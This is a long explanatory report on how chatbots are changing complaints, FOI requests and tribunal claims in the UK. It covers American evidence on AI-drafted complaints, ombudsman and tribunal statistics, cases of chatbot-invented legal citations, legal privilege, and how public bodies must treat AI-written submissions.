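American evidence is more favourable to the idea that chatbots help disadvantaged people. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It estimated that in the third quarter of 2024, AI accounted for 19.9% of the text from areas with fewer graduates than their state's median, compared with 17.4% from areas with more. New technology is normally adopted more in areas with more graduates. AI's share was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), which is the usual pattern.

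Language seems to have mattered too. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, used the same database and found that early use was concentrated in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home, but that the difference had mostly gone by 2024.

Both studies compare areas, so the chatbot users in an area with few graduates may be those graduates. The database also contains only people who complained, so it can show that AI use is widespread among complainants from less educated areas, but not how many of their neighbours had a grievance and did not complain. JUSTICE began with everyone who had a dispute, which is one reason the British and American findings can differ without either being wrong.

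### Do AI-drafted complaints win more often?

The 18% estimate that Rosenbaum cited comes from Liang and colleagues, and refers to 18% of the text, not 18% of the complaints. They measured how often words appear across a large collection and estimated what mixture of human and AI writing would produce that pattern, without classifying individual letters. On complaints from before ChatGPT, the method had a false positive rate of 1.5%. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and had only reached 17.7% a year later. Either most of the people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or newer models had become harder to detect.

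None of this shows whether the letters worked. Shin and colleagues have done the most thorough study of that question so far.

#### The American complaint records

Researchers ran 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through AI-detection software and counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. By this strict test, the share of AI-written complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. The researchers then compared outcomes among 244,407 complaints from December 2022 onwards, treating those that scored 5% or less as the human group. Firms gave relief, either money or another remedy, in 49.3% of the probable AI complaints and 39.9% of the human group.

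That gap of 9.4 percentage points could have other causes, since people who use chatbots may have stronger cases or be more persistent. To account for this, the researchers first predicted whether each complaint was AI-written from how many households in the complainant's postal area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. They then used the difference between actual and predicted AI use to correct for hidden differences between users and non-users. They also controlled for complaint type, product, state, local income and education, and the content of the text. The estimated effect of using AI was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

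This method works only if the two local characteristics affect relief solely through chatbot use. As a check, the researchers looked at 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT's release and found no significant link between either characteristic and relief. The check can't rule out the influence of something else that changed around the time of the release, such as how firms treated customers in those areas, but it makes the result much more credible than the simple comparison.

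In the model, the people who turned to AI also appeared to be those who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, so Shin and colleagues call chatbots an "equalizer".

#### The experiments

The researchers then ran three experiments in which 1,010 participants in total acted as complaint handlers. Each participant read five complaints and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer compensation. Some complaints were originals from the database, and others were versions that ChatGPT had edited without changing the facts. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points in the first experiment and by 0.32 in the second, whose participants had worked in finance. The third experiment matched the original and edited complaints for length, and the gain fell to 0.17.

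In an earlier pilot study of unedited complaints, those that had won money in real life scored 0.53 points higher than those that had not. The effect of changing the wording was between a third and three fifths of that difference. The comparison is rough because the complaints and participants differed, and because a rating costs nothing while compensation costs a firm money.

The smaller effect in the third experiment may mean that longer complaints are more persuasive, though that experiment also used different complaints, and ChatGPT was asked only to make them clearer. If length helps, people have a reason to send the long letters that staff find tiring.

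If better-written complaints win more often than others with the same facts, firms have been underpaying people who write badly. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with similar facts alike.

#### Would the same happen in the UK?

No British study has tested whether AI-assisted complaints are more or less likely to be effective, and Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* leaves the question open. There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect than in America.

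In the American system, the regulator passes the complaint to the firm, and the firm decides whether to offer anything. It can settle a doubtful case because paying is cheaper than arguing. A British council has less freedom to do that because it spends public money under its own policies. An ombudsman obtains the council's records, so how well the complaint describes a missed assessment matters less than the dates recorded in the file. Presentation probably matters most when someone must judge quickly from the letter alone, such as when an ombudsman's staff decide which complaints to take on.

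The data are also old, ending in March 2024, when people were using ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Those models already wrote fluent letters, so newer ones may add little to the presentation, although they are better at finding the relevant policy. If nearly everyone's complaint is well written, good writing also no longer makes one stand out. A well-organised letter with headings may have impressed a complaint handler in 2023, but by late 2026 it may make a council officer suspect a chatbot. The database doesn't identify the people who handled each complaint, so Shin and colleagues couldn't study how their reactions changed.

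The 6.9-point increase is for the same kind of complaint written with AI. It doesn't include the effect of people who would never have complained without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Suppose that 100 people complain without chatbots and 40 succeed. With chatbots, 47 of the same 100 succeed, and another 40 people with weaker cases also complain, of whom 8 succeed. The success rate falls from 40% to 39% (55 of 140), even though 15 more people get relief.

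Some German social courts largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims. There is no evidence that claimants' chances have improved, but this does not show that their chances stayed the same, because Schmitz and colleagues cite no comparison of claims written with and without AI. Even if the success rate had stayed the same, 55% more cases would mean 55% more successful claimants.

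The German courts may still be a better guide than American banks to what happens at a British ombudsman or benefit tribunal. A German social court must investigate the facts itself, whatever the claimant has written, so writing style should matter less. The American results are more relevant to a council's or school's first reply, where the body complained about decides the matter alone.

### What the ombudsman's figures can show

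Local Government Lawyer reported that the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 3,707 complaints in 2025–26. The ombudsman found fault in 86% of the complaints it investigated, but upheld complaints were only 13% of those it received. The two rates give opposite impressions of how often complainants are right, so people on either side of the argument can cite one that supports them.

The table compares the two years. The ombudsman's announcement for 2024–25 doesn't give the number received on the same basis, so that figure is calculated from the reported 33% rise.

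| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | about 20,800 | 27,625 |
| Dealt with (2024–25) or decided (2025–26) | 22,010 | 22,006 |
| Investigated | 4,441 | 4,335 |
| Upheld | 3,665 | 3,707 |
| Upheld as a share of investigated | 83% | 86% |
| Upheld as a share of received | about 18% | 13% |

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman received 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, 33% more than the year before. Comparing that total with the 22,010 it "dealt with" in the previous year would wrongly give a rise of 26%, because complaints received and complaints dealt with are different measures.

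The fall from 18% to 13% doesn't show that the extra complaints were weak. The ombudsman investigated no more cases than before, so the number it upheld could hardly have risen. The published totals would look much the same whether all the extra complaints were groundless or half of them were justified. If they were all groundless, the ombudsman would have turned them away, and if half were justified, it would have chosen the most serious to investigate. Either way, it would have upheld most of the cases it investigated.

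The 13% also depends on timing, because the service received about 5,600 more complaints than it decided, and some of those were presumably still open at the end of the year. Upheld complaints made up 17% of those decided in 2025–26 and 17% of those "dealt with" in 2024–25, though the two terms may not count the same thing. The ombudsman may also turn away a justified complaint because the person came before the council had given its final answer, or because they needed a tribunal.

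The 86% figure is also problematic because the ombudsman upholds a complaint if it finds some fault, even if it rejects most of what the person alleged. A letter that makes more allegations therefore has more chances of being upheld. If each allegation independently had a 10% chance of being right, a letter with three would have a 27% chance of at least one being right, and a letter with twelve would have a 72% chance. In practice, allegations in the same letter tend to be right or wrong together, so the true difference would be smaller.

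The figure also includes some complaints that the council had already put right. According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing on demand, the local government rate counts some cases upheld at the assessment stage, after an early remedy. Clarke, the local government ombudsman, said the number of complaints that councils had already resolved satisfactorily rose by 20% in 2025–26, which is good news about councils but adds to the count of failures.

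The same briefing gives uphold rates of 75% for the health ombudsman (including complaints partly upheld), 71% for the Housing Ombudsman and 86% for the Scottish ombudsman. It treats these rates as a sign that the additional complaints raise substantive issues. They are a weak sign, because an ombudsman under pressure becomes more selective about which complaints it investigates, which should raise the uphold rate even if the average complaint is getting worse. The high rates do rule out large numbers of baseless AI-drafted complaints passing the initial checks and taking up full investigations.

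An ombudsman could investigate a random sample of the complaints it would normally turn away to estimate what share are justified. If 60 out of 200 were justified, the true share would probably be between 24% and 36%. Asking the 200 complainants whether they had used a chatbot would begin to show whether AI-drafted complaints were weaker than the rest.

### Hidden failures and longer queues

More complaints can be useful even if most of them are wrong, because a complaint can also alert a public body to a fault that affects other people. Suppose a software error underpays 200 households. If 2% of them complain, the council gets four letters in a year and may treat each as a one-off. If 10% complain, it gets twenty, and somebody will probably notice that they describe the same error. The council can then repay all 200 households, so other people's use of AI can benefit even those who are offline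 and never complained.

Ombudsmen can spread the benefit further. In 2024–25 the local government ombudsman published nine major reports on recurring problems, and councils carried out more than 99% of its recommendations. Clarke argues that complaints, legal challenges and emergency interventions cost councils far more than running services well would. A council that ignores complaints to save money may therefore spend more overall.

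The old system was also an unfair way to keep numbers down. Schmitz and colleagues note that making a service harder to use mainly deters people who are poor, less confident online or otherwise vulnerable. The effort of writing a formal letter discouraged weak complaints, but it also discouraged a carer who had a strong complaint and no time to write it, while a retired professional with a trivial grievance could easily complain.

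The objection is that an extra complaint uses time that somebody else needed. Some redress loses most of its value if it comes late. If a council fails to arrange speech therapy for a five-year-old, an apology and a payment a year later don't make up for the therapy the child missed. Extra complaints also yield less and less information, since the council learns almost nothing from the fortieth letter about the software error that it hadn't learned by the twentieth.

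The delay also affects people who didn't use a chatbot, who made up five out of six people with a dispute in JUSTICE's survey. They could also lose out when ombudsmen choose which complaints to investigate. If the American findings apply to the staff who make that choice, a polished complaint might displace an equally serious one from someone who writes badly. Chatbots would still put their users on a more equal footing, but people who write badly and don't use one would be worse off than before. Ombudsmen train their staff to disregard the quality of the writing, but no research shows whether they succeed.

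At the local government ombudsman, upheld complaints rose by only 42 in 2025–26. Any large gain in redress must therefore have come from simpler settlements or from councils that put things right before the ombudsman was involved. Councils answer far more complaints than the ombudsman and have no cap on how many they can uphold, so an AI-drafted letter has the best chance of making a difference there. England has no national count of the complaints that councils uphold themselves.

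## Where does a chatbot fall short of a lawyer, in complaints and at tribunals?

A chatbot can do much of a lawyer's writing and some of the research. It is weaker at checking the client's story and turning down hopeless cases, and it isn't accountable for its mistakes. These gaps often do little harm in a complaint, because a council officer will look up a missing payment whatever the letter says about the law. At a tribunal or in court, a person can lose the case or a lot of money because of them.

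### What people pay a lawyer for

In spring 2026, Sir Colin Birss, who became Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales) that November, tested the public version of ChatGPT by asking whether he could sue a builder who had broken his window while fixing the kitchen. According to his account in *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), the answer was that he potentially could. It covered negligence, contract, remedies, the builder's insurance and the small claims track, and ended with questions about how the accident happened, whether he had anything in writing and whether the builder accepted responsibility. Birss thought this was just like a new client's first exchange with a lawyer.

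A lawyer would also have needed to know where the house was. ChatGPT described the position "in the UK", but the UK has three legal systems, and a homeowner in Glasgow can't use the small claims track because Scotland has its own procedure. None of the questions that Birss quotes was about location. Location also matters in complaints, since each nation has its own ombudsmen and Scotland has its own freedom of information law.

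A lawyer also tests the client's facts. A solicitor would ask to see the builder's contract and might notice that the client signed something accepting the work. A chatbot can read a contract too, but only if the client thinks to upload it. In the DLawBench experiments described earlier, models tended to build legal support for the client's version before testing it.

Solicitors working on a "no win, no fee" basis also have a financial reason to reject weak cases, because they earn nothing from a case that fails. A chatbot company loses nothing when a user's appeal fails. Solicitors who charge by the hour are paid even if the case fails, but they must still tell clients about the likely costs and whether the case is worth them.

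Lawyers also owe duties to the court, which come before their duties to the client. In the Upper Tribunal case *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), two legal representatives had to explain why their papers contained false cases. The judges said that a lawyer who cites such cases without proper checks is likely to be referred to a regulator, and that a supervisor who fails to catch a junior's false citations may be more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check their own. No regulator can discipline a chatbot for misleading a tribunal, so responsibility falls on the person who submits its work.

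Solicitors must also carry insurance, which can compensate a client who loses money through negligent advice. Chatbot companies usually say in their terms that users should not treat the output as professional advice. If a chatbot gets an appeal deadline wrong and a child misses a year of speech therapy as a result, the parent will probably get nothing from the company.

Most people writing to a council would not have hired a lawyer, though. Birss says "a real lawyer will be far better than these chatbots" but that many of the people using them would never see one (Rose, 2026, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*). In his experience, AI often helps litigants in person (people who conduct a case without a lawyer) explain their case more clearly and make more relevant points.

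A couple in their 70s who could not afford legal advice successfully appealed without a lawyer against a suspended possession order that their housing association had obtained. They had borrowed from a relative to pay £1,488 for a specialist AI legal research tool. *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026) reports that the High Court ordered the association to repay that cost in November 2026. Mr Justice Sweeting said that the tool had made a real contribution to a careful and reasonably focused case, and stressed that the couple had not used a general or free chatbot. The dispute was about what the tenancy agreement meant, which suits a research tool better than a dispute over who said what. If the couple had lost, they would have had to bear the cost of the tool themselves.

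### Does legal privilege protect a conversation with a chatbot?

Under English law, legal professional privilege probably doesn't protect conversations with a public chatbot. This privilege lets people keep certain communications from their opponents and the court. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes its two forms. Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client for the purpose of legal advice. Litigation privilege covers confidential communications with third parties, made mainly to obtain information or advice for a case that has begun or that someone reasonably expects.

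Legal advice privilege is very unlikely to cover conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot isn't a lawyer. In *Prudential* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend the privilege to tax accountants, even though they give expert advice on tax law. Extending it to chatbots would meet the same objections.

Someone without a lawyer has a better argument under litigation privilege. Mondaq's *New York court finds client chats with generative AI tool Claude* points out that English law doesn't require a lawyer to have created or requested the material. A claimant who uses a chatbot mainly to prepare a tribunal case might therefore qualify, but only if the conversation is confidential.

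In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal said that uploading confidential documents to a tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and waives privilege. The case was about lawyers' false citations, so the judges didn't need to decide the point. Goodwin's *Proceed With Caution* (2026) explains that their remarks are not binding but are likely to be influential. The official guidance for judges, quoted in Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, also treats anything typed into a public chatbot as "published to all the world".

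That description is open to challenge. Strangers can't normally open someone else's ChatGPT conversation, and an email doesn't stop being confidential because it passes through a company's servers. Birss accepted that there may be more to say about what happens to information in these systems, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential. The Upper Tribunal thought that closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoided the problem. Using a closed tool would strengthen a claim to litigation privilege, but the tool still isn't a lawyer for the purposes of legal advice privilege.

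American courts have been more generous to people without lawyers. In *Heppner*, a federal court in New York refused to protect a defendant's chatbot conversations because his lawyers had not directed him to create them. Two other decisions, *Warner* and *Morgan*, suggest that a self-represented person's conversations can be protected, according to Mondaq's *US courts find privilege applies to use of public AI tools*. These rulings don't bind UK courts, but a litigant in person could cite them.

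The complaints procedure gives a council no right to see how a resident prepared a letter, so the confidentiality of a chat seldom matters in an ordinary complaint. In a court case, each side may have to show the other its relevant documents. A tenant who typed "I did forget to report the leak until March" might have to hand over that admission. People who may end up in court should assume their opponent could read the chat. They should also leave out other people's names and medical details, which a chatbot rarely needs to draft a letter.

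### Typical errors

#### Invented cases

Marc Gunnarsson represented himself at the Upper Tribunal when HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) tried to recover £12,918 in coronavirus support payments. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC* reports that his written argument cited three tribunal decisions that a chatbot had made up. HMRC noticed that the decisions were fake, although he had filed the argument only the day before the hearing.

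A false citation can be hard to spot because parts of it are often true. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath*, one party cited a 2018 Court of Appeal decision between a Ms Chapman and an NHS trust. Leathes Prior's *The case of the fake cases* quotes the judge as explaining that a county court had heard a case between parties with those names in 2016, but that there had been no appeal in 2018. A search for the names alone would have seemed to confirm the citation.

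Lawyers also cite cases wrongly. In one of the Upper Tribunal immigration cases, a firm of solicitors cited a decision for a point it didn't decide, and gave the wrong court and reference number. The judge reading the papers recognised the decision as one of his own.

#### Foreign or repealed law

Browne Jacobson, which defends schools and councils, says that AI-assisted claims sometimes rely on legal grounds for suing that don't exist in English law. Chatbots have learned from a lot of American text, so they may suggest an American ground when the user hasn't mentioned the country.

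Changes in the law create a similar risk. On 1 May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act ended "no-fault" evictions by private landlords in England. A chatbot that relies on older training data could tell a tenant that the landlord can still evict them without a reason. Searching the web reduces this risk, but it may return an outdated page.

#### The wrong remedy or body

Browne Jacobson describes a claimant who used AI to calculate losses of more than £150,000. The court awarded less than a tenth of that. The firm says no evidence supported the figure and that it made a settlement impossible, so both sides spent far more on the case than a reasonable early settlement would have cost. The firm doesn't name the case, and it has an interest in showing such claims are weak. Still, someone who expects £150,000 is less likely to accept a sensible offer of £10,000.

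The firm has also seen claims that apply a legal test to the wrong party. Wiltshire Council has found that complaints can go wrong in the same way. A letter that gets the law right is little use if it goes to an organisation that can't fix the problem.

#### A lawsuit in place of a complaint

In *KDY v Langham*, a claim against schools and a local authority ran to 300 pages and 1,009 numbered paragraphs, plus a "causation map" and other documents. In August 2026 the High Court struck out the whole claim, ending the case without a full trial. Browne Jacobson, which acted for the defendants, says the structure fits a pattern it sees in AI-assisted claims, but doesn't say the claimant admitted using AI.

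Nobody outside the case can tell whether a complaint would have given that claimant what they wanted. In general, though, the complaints procedure is the better route for a parent who wants an explanation and an apology from a school. A court mostly decides whether the school broke the law and owes money, and it may never consider the parent's account of what happened if the claim has no proper legal basis.

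#### Missed deadlines

A person who asks a chatbot for a strong complaint about a refused benefit may get a well-written one, send it, and miss the one-month deadline for a formal challenge while waiting for an answer. Complaining doesn't normally extend the time for an appeal. The chatbot also can't calculate the deadline unless it knows the date on the decision letter.

Tribunals are strict about deadlines. In *Stephens v HSE*, a woman without a lawyer asked the Employment Appeal Tribunal to accept appeals filed after its 42-day limit, and it refused. Solicitors Journal's *Stephens v HSE* reports that her records confirmed longstanding medical conditions but did not show that these had stopped her meeting deadlines in early 2024. AI played no reported part in the case, but someone who filed late because a chatbot gave them the wrong date would probably find it just as hard to get more time.

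### How often are chatbots wrong about UK law?

These cases show how chatbots fail but not how often, because published judgments cover the false citations that somebody caught, not the correct answers chatbots gave. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review by a Cambridge academic, which found that organisations measure whether AI makes the justice system more efficient but not whether it helps people with their legal problems.

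UK judges have informally tested some named products. Birss's question to ChatGPT was one such test. In another, the Upper Tribunal asked Google's AI about *Horleston*, a Court of Appeal case that doesn't exist. The AI described the case and named the judges who had supposedly decided it. When the tribunal changed the wording slightly, the AI named different judges, all of whom were sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. The judge in *Taiwo* found that Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, could reproduce the false Chapman reference.

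The *Horleston* test suggests that asking a chatbot the same question several times in different words can expose an invented case. If the details change, some of them must be wrong, but consistent details don't prove that the case is real.

None of these tests gives an error rate, and developers have updated both products since. In June 2025 the High Court said in *Ayinde*, the leading English case on false citations, that freely available chatbots were "not capable of conducting reliable legal research". The technology has advanced a lot since then, but the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025, after *Ayinde* was widely publicised. Chatbots may have become more accurate over those months, with errors increasing only because more people were using them.

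Even a low error rate adds up in a letter with many legal references. If a chatbot gets 95% of its references right, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong reference is 5% in a letter with one and about 46% in a letter with twelve (1 − 0.95¹²). The 95% is invented, but the calculation shows why removing unnecessary law also makes a letter less likely to contain an error.

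### What changes at a tribunal or in court

In a complaint, the public body does most of the work. Tribunals and courts expect more of the person who brings the case, and the county court can also order the loser to pay the winner's legal costs. The table gives the usual rules in England, which have exceptions.

| Route | Fee to start | Time limit | Who establishes the facts | Paying the other side's costs |
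|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a council | None | Usually 12 months | The council checks its records | No |
| Benefit appeal | None | Usually one month after reconsideration | The tribunal asks questions, and the claimant brings evidence | No |
| Employment tribunal claim | None | Months, not years, and the claimant must contact the conciliation service Acas first | Each side brings documents and witnesses | Only in limited cases, such as unreasonable conduct |
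| County court claim | Depends on the amount claimed | Usually six years for contracts and three for injuries | The claimant must prove the case | The loser normally pays, but very little on the small claims track |

The immigration tribunal charges for most appeals. The official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows that 17% of the appeals the tribunal closed in April to June 2026 ended because the person hadn't paid, and another 9% were invalid or late. Better legal argument would not have saved any of these appeals, which total about 4,400 of 17,000. The figures don't show how many of these people had a lawyer or used a chatbot.

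A chatbot helps least with evidence. It can list what a claimant needs to prove, but it can't supply a missing email or answer a judge's questions at the hearing. It can even weaken a witness statement, which is valuable because it contains what the witness remembers. If a chatbot adds a detail the witness doesn't remember, the other side may expose it during questioning, and the judge may then doubt the rest of the statement.

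The risk of paying the other side's costs changes the calculation most. In the parking example in the section on how chatbots make complaining easier, a 25% chance of winning was worth taking because a driver who lost would lose only the time spent. Suppose instead that a person has a 25% chance of winning £5,000 but would have to pay £4,000 of the other side's costs after losing. The expected gain is £1,250 and the expected cost is £3,000, so the claim isn't worth bringing even if a chatbot drafts it for free. A person who asks only for help with drafting may never see that calculation.

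### Employment tribunal figures for April to June 2026

Employment tribunals received 14,000 single claims in those three months, 28% more than a year earlier. (A single claim involves one worker rather than a group with similar cases.) The tribunals closed 6,100, which was 6% fewer, and had 70,000 open at the end of June, up 51%. At that rate of closure, it would take almost three years to clear the open cases, even if no new ones arrived. The official figures may overcount open single claims by about 3%, which is small compared with the 51% rise.

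In *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal*, the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper says it believes AI is responsible for a considerable part of the growth in claims by litigants in person. The official statistics can't confirm this because they don't record whether claimants used AI. The government has also suspended the data on how many claimants had a lawyer while it combines records from two computer systems. The firm cites government figures showing that one case in three has a litigant in person, but these date from 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots.

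Disputes were already increasing before the tribunal stage. Most claimants must first notify Acas, and the number of individual cases it received each month rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. Notifying Acas requires a short form and no legal argument, so easier drafting can't explain much of that rise. Chatbots could still have contributed by telling people that they might have a claim.

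At other tribunals, appeals about benefits rose by 55%, to 46,000, while immigration appeals fell by 21%. Among the benefits appeals, those about Disability Living Allowance almost tripled, while those about Universal Credit rose by 48%. As with the two kinds of Welsh complaint, access to chatbots can't explain these differences between subjects, but the number of decisions that departments made might. AI could still have raised the number of appeals in every group.

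The benefit figures may eventually help show whether the extra cases are weak. Claimants won 60% of the appeals decided at a hearing, the same as a year before. But cases took 37 weeks on average, so most of those claimants had appealed before the recent surge. If the success rate stays near 60% once the newer appeals are heard, it will be hard to argue that chatbots have led to a large number of hopeless cases.

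### How judges treat false citations

Judges have mostly criticised litigants in person for false citations without punishing them. In *Rafique v HMRC*, a former restaurant owner sent the tax tribunal several AI-written documents without checking them. Some of the cases they cited were invented, and others were real but didn't support the points made. City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that the judge dismissed his appeal but expressed sympathy, and that he avoided a contempt of court charge.

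The Court of Appeal was equally understanding towards a mother who had cited non-existent and irrelevant cases in a family dispute. The judges accepted that she had not meant to mislead them, the Law Gazette reports. Lord Justice Baker called it "entirely understandable" that people without lawyers turn to AI, but said all parties "owe a duty to the court" (quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use*).

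In *Taiwo*, a litigation friend, who conducts a case on someone else's behalf, relied on false citations. According to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, the judge held that these are just as unacceptable from people without legal training, though the penalty may differ from a lawyer's. A different penalty seems fair, because a solicitor has training, paid databases and a professional duty to check, while many litigants in person don't know where to look up a case.

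Citing a false case can harm a claimant even if the tribunal doesn't punish them for it. The case can't support the argument that depends on it, and a judge who has found one may read the rest more sceptically. Length can do similar damage. A claimant known as CX, who had won £53,782.86 for discrimination and harassment, asked an employment tribunal to reconsider the award and sent it four documents. The judge refused and said that the documents, apparently written by AI, would have been easier to understand in CX's own words, the Law Gazette reports. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, listed in Employment Cases Update's *Practice and procedure*, a claimant used ChatGPT to produce a 300-page skeleton argument, a document that is meant to be a short outline.

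#### The rules on AI in court documents

Civil courts in England and Wales have no general ban on AI. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts “should have to declare AI use” to court* (2026) summarises the final recommendations of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published in October 2026. Lawyers would not have to declare that AI helped with documents for which they take professional responsibility. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would make a similar declaration. The committee that writes the court rules still has to act on these proposals.

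The working group behind these recommendations had no remit to consider how litigants in person use AI. It recommended that the Civil Justice Council, with the rules committee, consider guidance for them "as a matter of urgency". The Council's *Interim Report and Consultation Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) notes that, for now, the official guidance for judges has a section on these litigants' use of AI.

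Birss also wants a limit of perhaps five pages for explaining a case, with as many supporting documents as the person likes. The Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal already have page limits for lawyers. A limit would help judges and might also help litigants who don't know which of a chatbot's twenty points to drop, if somebody helps them choose.

The Upper Tribunal has gone further and now requires legal representatives to confirm, on its judicial review form, that every authority exists, can be found from the reference given, and supports the point. Litigants in person don't have to sign this, but the same three checks are a good test for any letter that mentions the law.

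### Cutting a draft to one page

The Information Commissioner advises people who use AI to write FOI requests to keep the text concise and the tone appropriate, and to check that the chatbot hasn't changed what they are asking for, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance*. People should also check which law applies and which authority to write to. An unclear FOI request can delay the answer, because the 20 working days start again if the authority has to ask what the person meant. CMS reports that guidance from Parentkind and the Department for Education similarly asks parents to be clear and relevant and to use AI "with caution".

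The consumer group Which? suggests preparing before using a chatbot. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, Lipson advises people to learn their rights from a reputable source, then give the chatbot a summary of the case and a timeline. Her example prompt asks for a letter saying that a bank has broken particular rules. The prompt tells the chatbot what to conclude, so it works only if the person has already established that the bank broke those rules.

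Suppose the invented carer from earlier, whose council missed two payments for her father's care, lives in England. Her chatbot has written a four-page draft with six references. She looks up the laws on the government's legislation website and the case on Find Case Law and BAILII, which are free collections of judgments.

| Reference in the draft | What she finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A Court of Appeal case on late care payments | Neither collection has it | Delete |
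| Data Protection Act 1998 | The 2018 Act replaced it, and her complaint isn't about data | Delete |
| Consumer Rights Act 2015 | It is real, but covers traders selling to consumers | Delete |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | It is real, but she doesn't need it to ask for a missing payment | Delete |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | It doesn't cover English councils | Delete |
| Section 4 of the council's payments policy | It promises to look into missing payments within five working days | Keep |

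The free collections don't contain every judgment, so the Court of Appeal case might exist. She should still delete the citation, because she can't check what the case decided and her complaint doesn't depend on it.

She then keeps only the dates, the fault, the harm and the remedy she wants:

> I am complaining about two missing care payments. You pay me £640 on the first of each month to buy care for my father. The payments due on 1 September and 1 October 2026 did not arrive, though the November payment did. I rang on 3 September, 10 September and 5 October. Each time your staff promised to ring back, but nobody did. Section 4 of your payments policy says that you will look into a missing payment within five working days. To keep the carer, I spent £900 of my savings and borrowed £380 from my sister, which I still owe her. Please pay the missing £1,280, tell me why the payments stopped,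 and apologise for not ringing back. I attach my bank statements for September and October.

She adds her name, phone number and reference number after copying the letter out, so she never has to type them into the chatbot. The letter makes no threats and doesn't mention an ombudsman, because the council hasn't yet had a chance to answer.

If the council had stopped the payments on purpose, for example because it had decided her father no longer qualified, she would need to challenge that decision as well as the missed calls. So before sending the complaint, she should read any recent letters from the council and look for a deadline.

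She can ask the chatbot to shorten the letter further, but she should then check every date and amount against her bank statements again, because a chatbot can change them when rewriting.

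## What may a public body do with a submission that appears to be written by AI?

A public body can't reject an FOI request or a complaint just because a chatbot wrote it. It must deal with the contents under the same rules as for any other letter. Those rules let staff ask what the person means, refuse requests that would cost too much to answer, and restrict contact with people who behave unreasonably.

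Under ICO guidance of 6 May 2026, a public body must respond to an FOI request generated from an AI prompt if the request meets the ordinary legal conditions. The guidance answers "Not necessarily" to the question of whether AI makes a request invalid, and compares AI to "other kinds of technology". In the ICO's announcement, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), Deborah Clark, a manager at the ICO, said the guidance "does not change the law or create new requirements".

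English councils have a similar starting point for complaints. Under the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's Code, they should accept a complaint "unless there is a valid reason not to do so", and should not use blanket rules to exclude complaints. A ban on AI-drafted complaints would be hard to reconcile with the Code. Staff also couldn't apply it fairly, because they can't reliably recognise AI text.

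### FOI requests

The steps below are in the order a caseworker would take them. They apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and to UK government departments everywhere.

#### Is the request valid?

Section 8 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires a written request with a real name, a reply address and a description of the information. The ICO's *Recognising a request made under the Freedom of Information Act (section 8)* calls this "not a hard test to satisfy". A request is still valid if it is rude or appears in a long letter about something else. If an officer misses one sentence on page 17 of a 20-page complaint asking for waiting-list figures, the council has still received an FOI request, and the 20-working-day limit for replying has started.

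Legal mistakes don't invalidate a request either, and the ICO points out that people also make mistakes without AI. It encourages officers to correct misunderstandings politely, and they may tell the requester that AI appears to have complicated the request.

The real-name requirement is the condition most likely to exclude automated requests, because a request made under a pseudonym is invalid. The ICO refers authorities to its section 8 guidance if they suspect that a bot is sending requests without human involvement. Under that guidance, a journalist who asks on behalf of a newspaper must name the newspaper, or the request is invalid. By the same reasoning, software that files a request for someone would have to give that person's name. But authorities should normally take names at face value, so they would rarely catch a bot that used a realistic name.

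#### Does the authority need to ask what the person means?

Officers must read a request objectively and ignore any insults in it. The ICO's *Interpreting and clarifying requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000* gives the example of someone who asks for the reasons behind a "ridiculous decision" to close an advice line. The authority can't claim to hold no information on the grounds that the decision wasn't ridiculous.

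If a request's wording has two reasonable meanings, the authority must ask which one the person intended. The London Borough of Richmond received a request for "all working papers and documents attached to agendas". It considered only the working papers attached to agendas, but the person could also have meant all working papers, attached or not. The tribunal found that the council had broken the law by overlooking the second meaning.

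The authority has to ask for clarification as soon as possible, and within the original 20 working days. A fresh 20 working days starts the day after the clarification arrives. If the requester takes ten working days to reply, the authority's answer is due on day 32 if it asked on day 2, but not until day 45 if it asked on day 15. A confusing request can therefore more than double the wait, especially if the authority is slow to ask for clarification.

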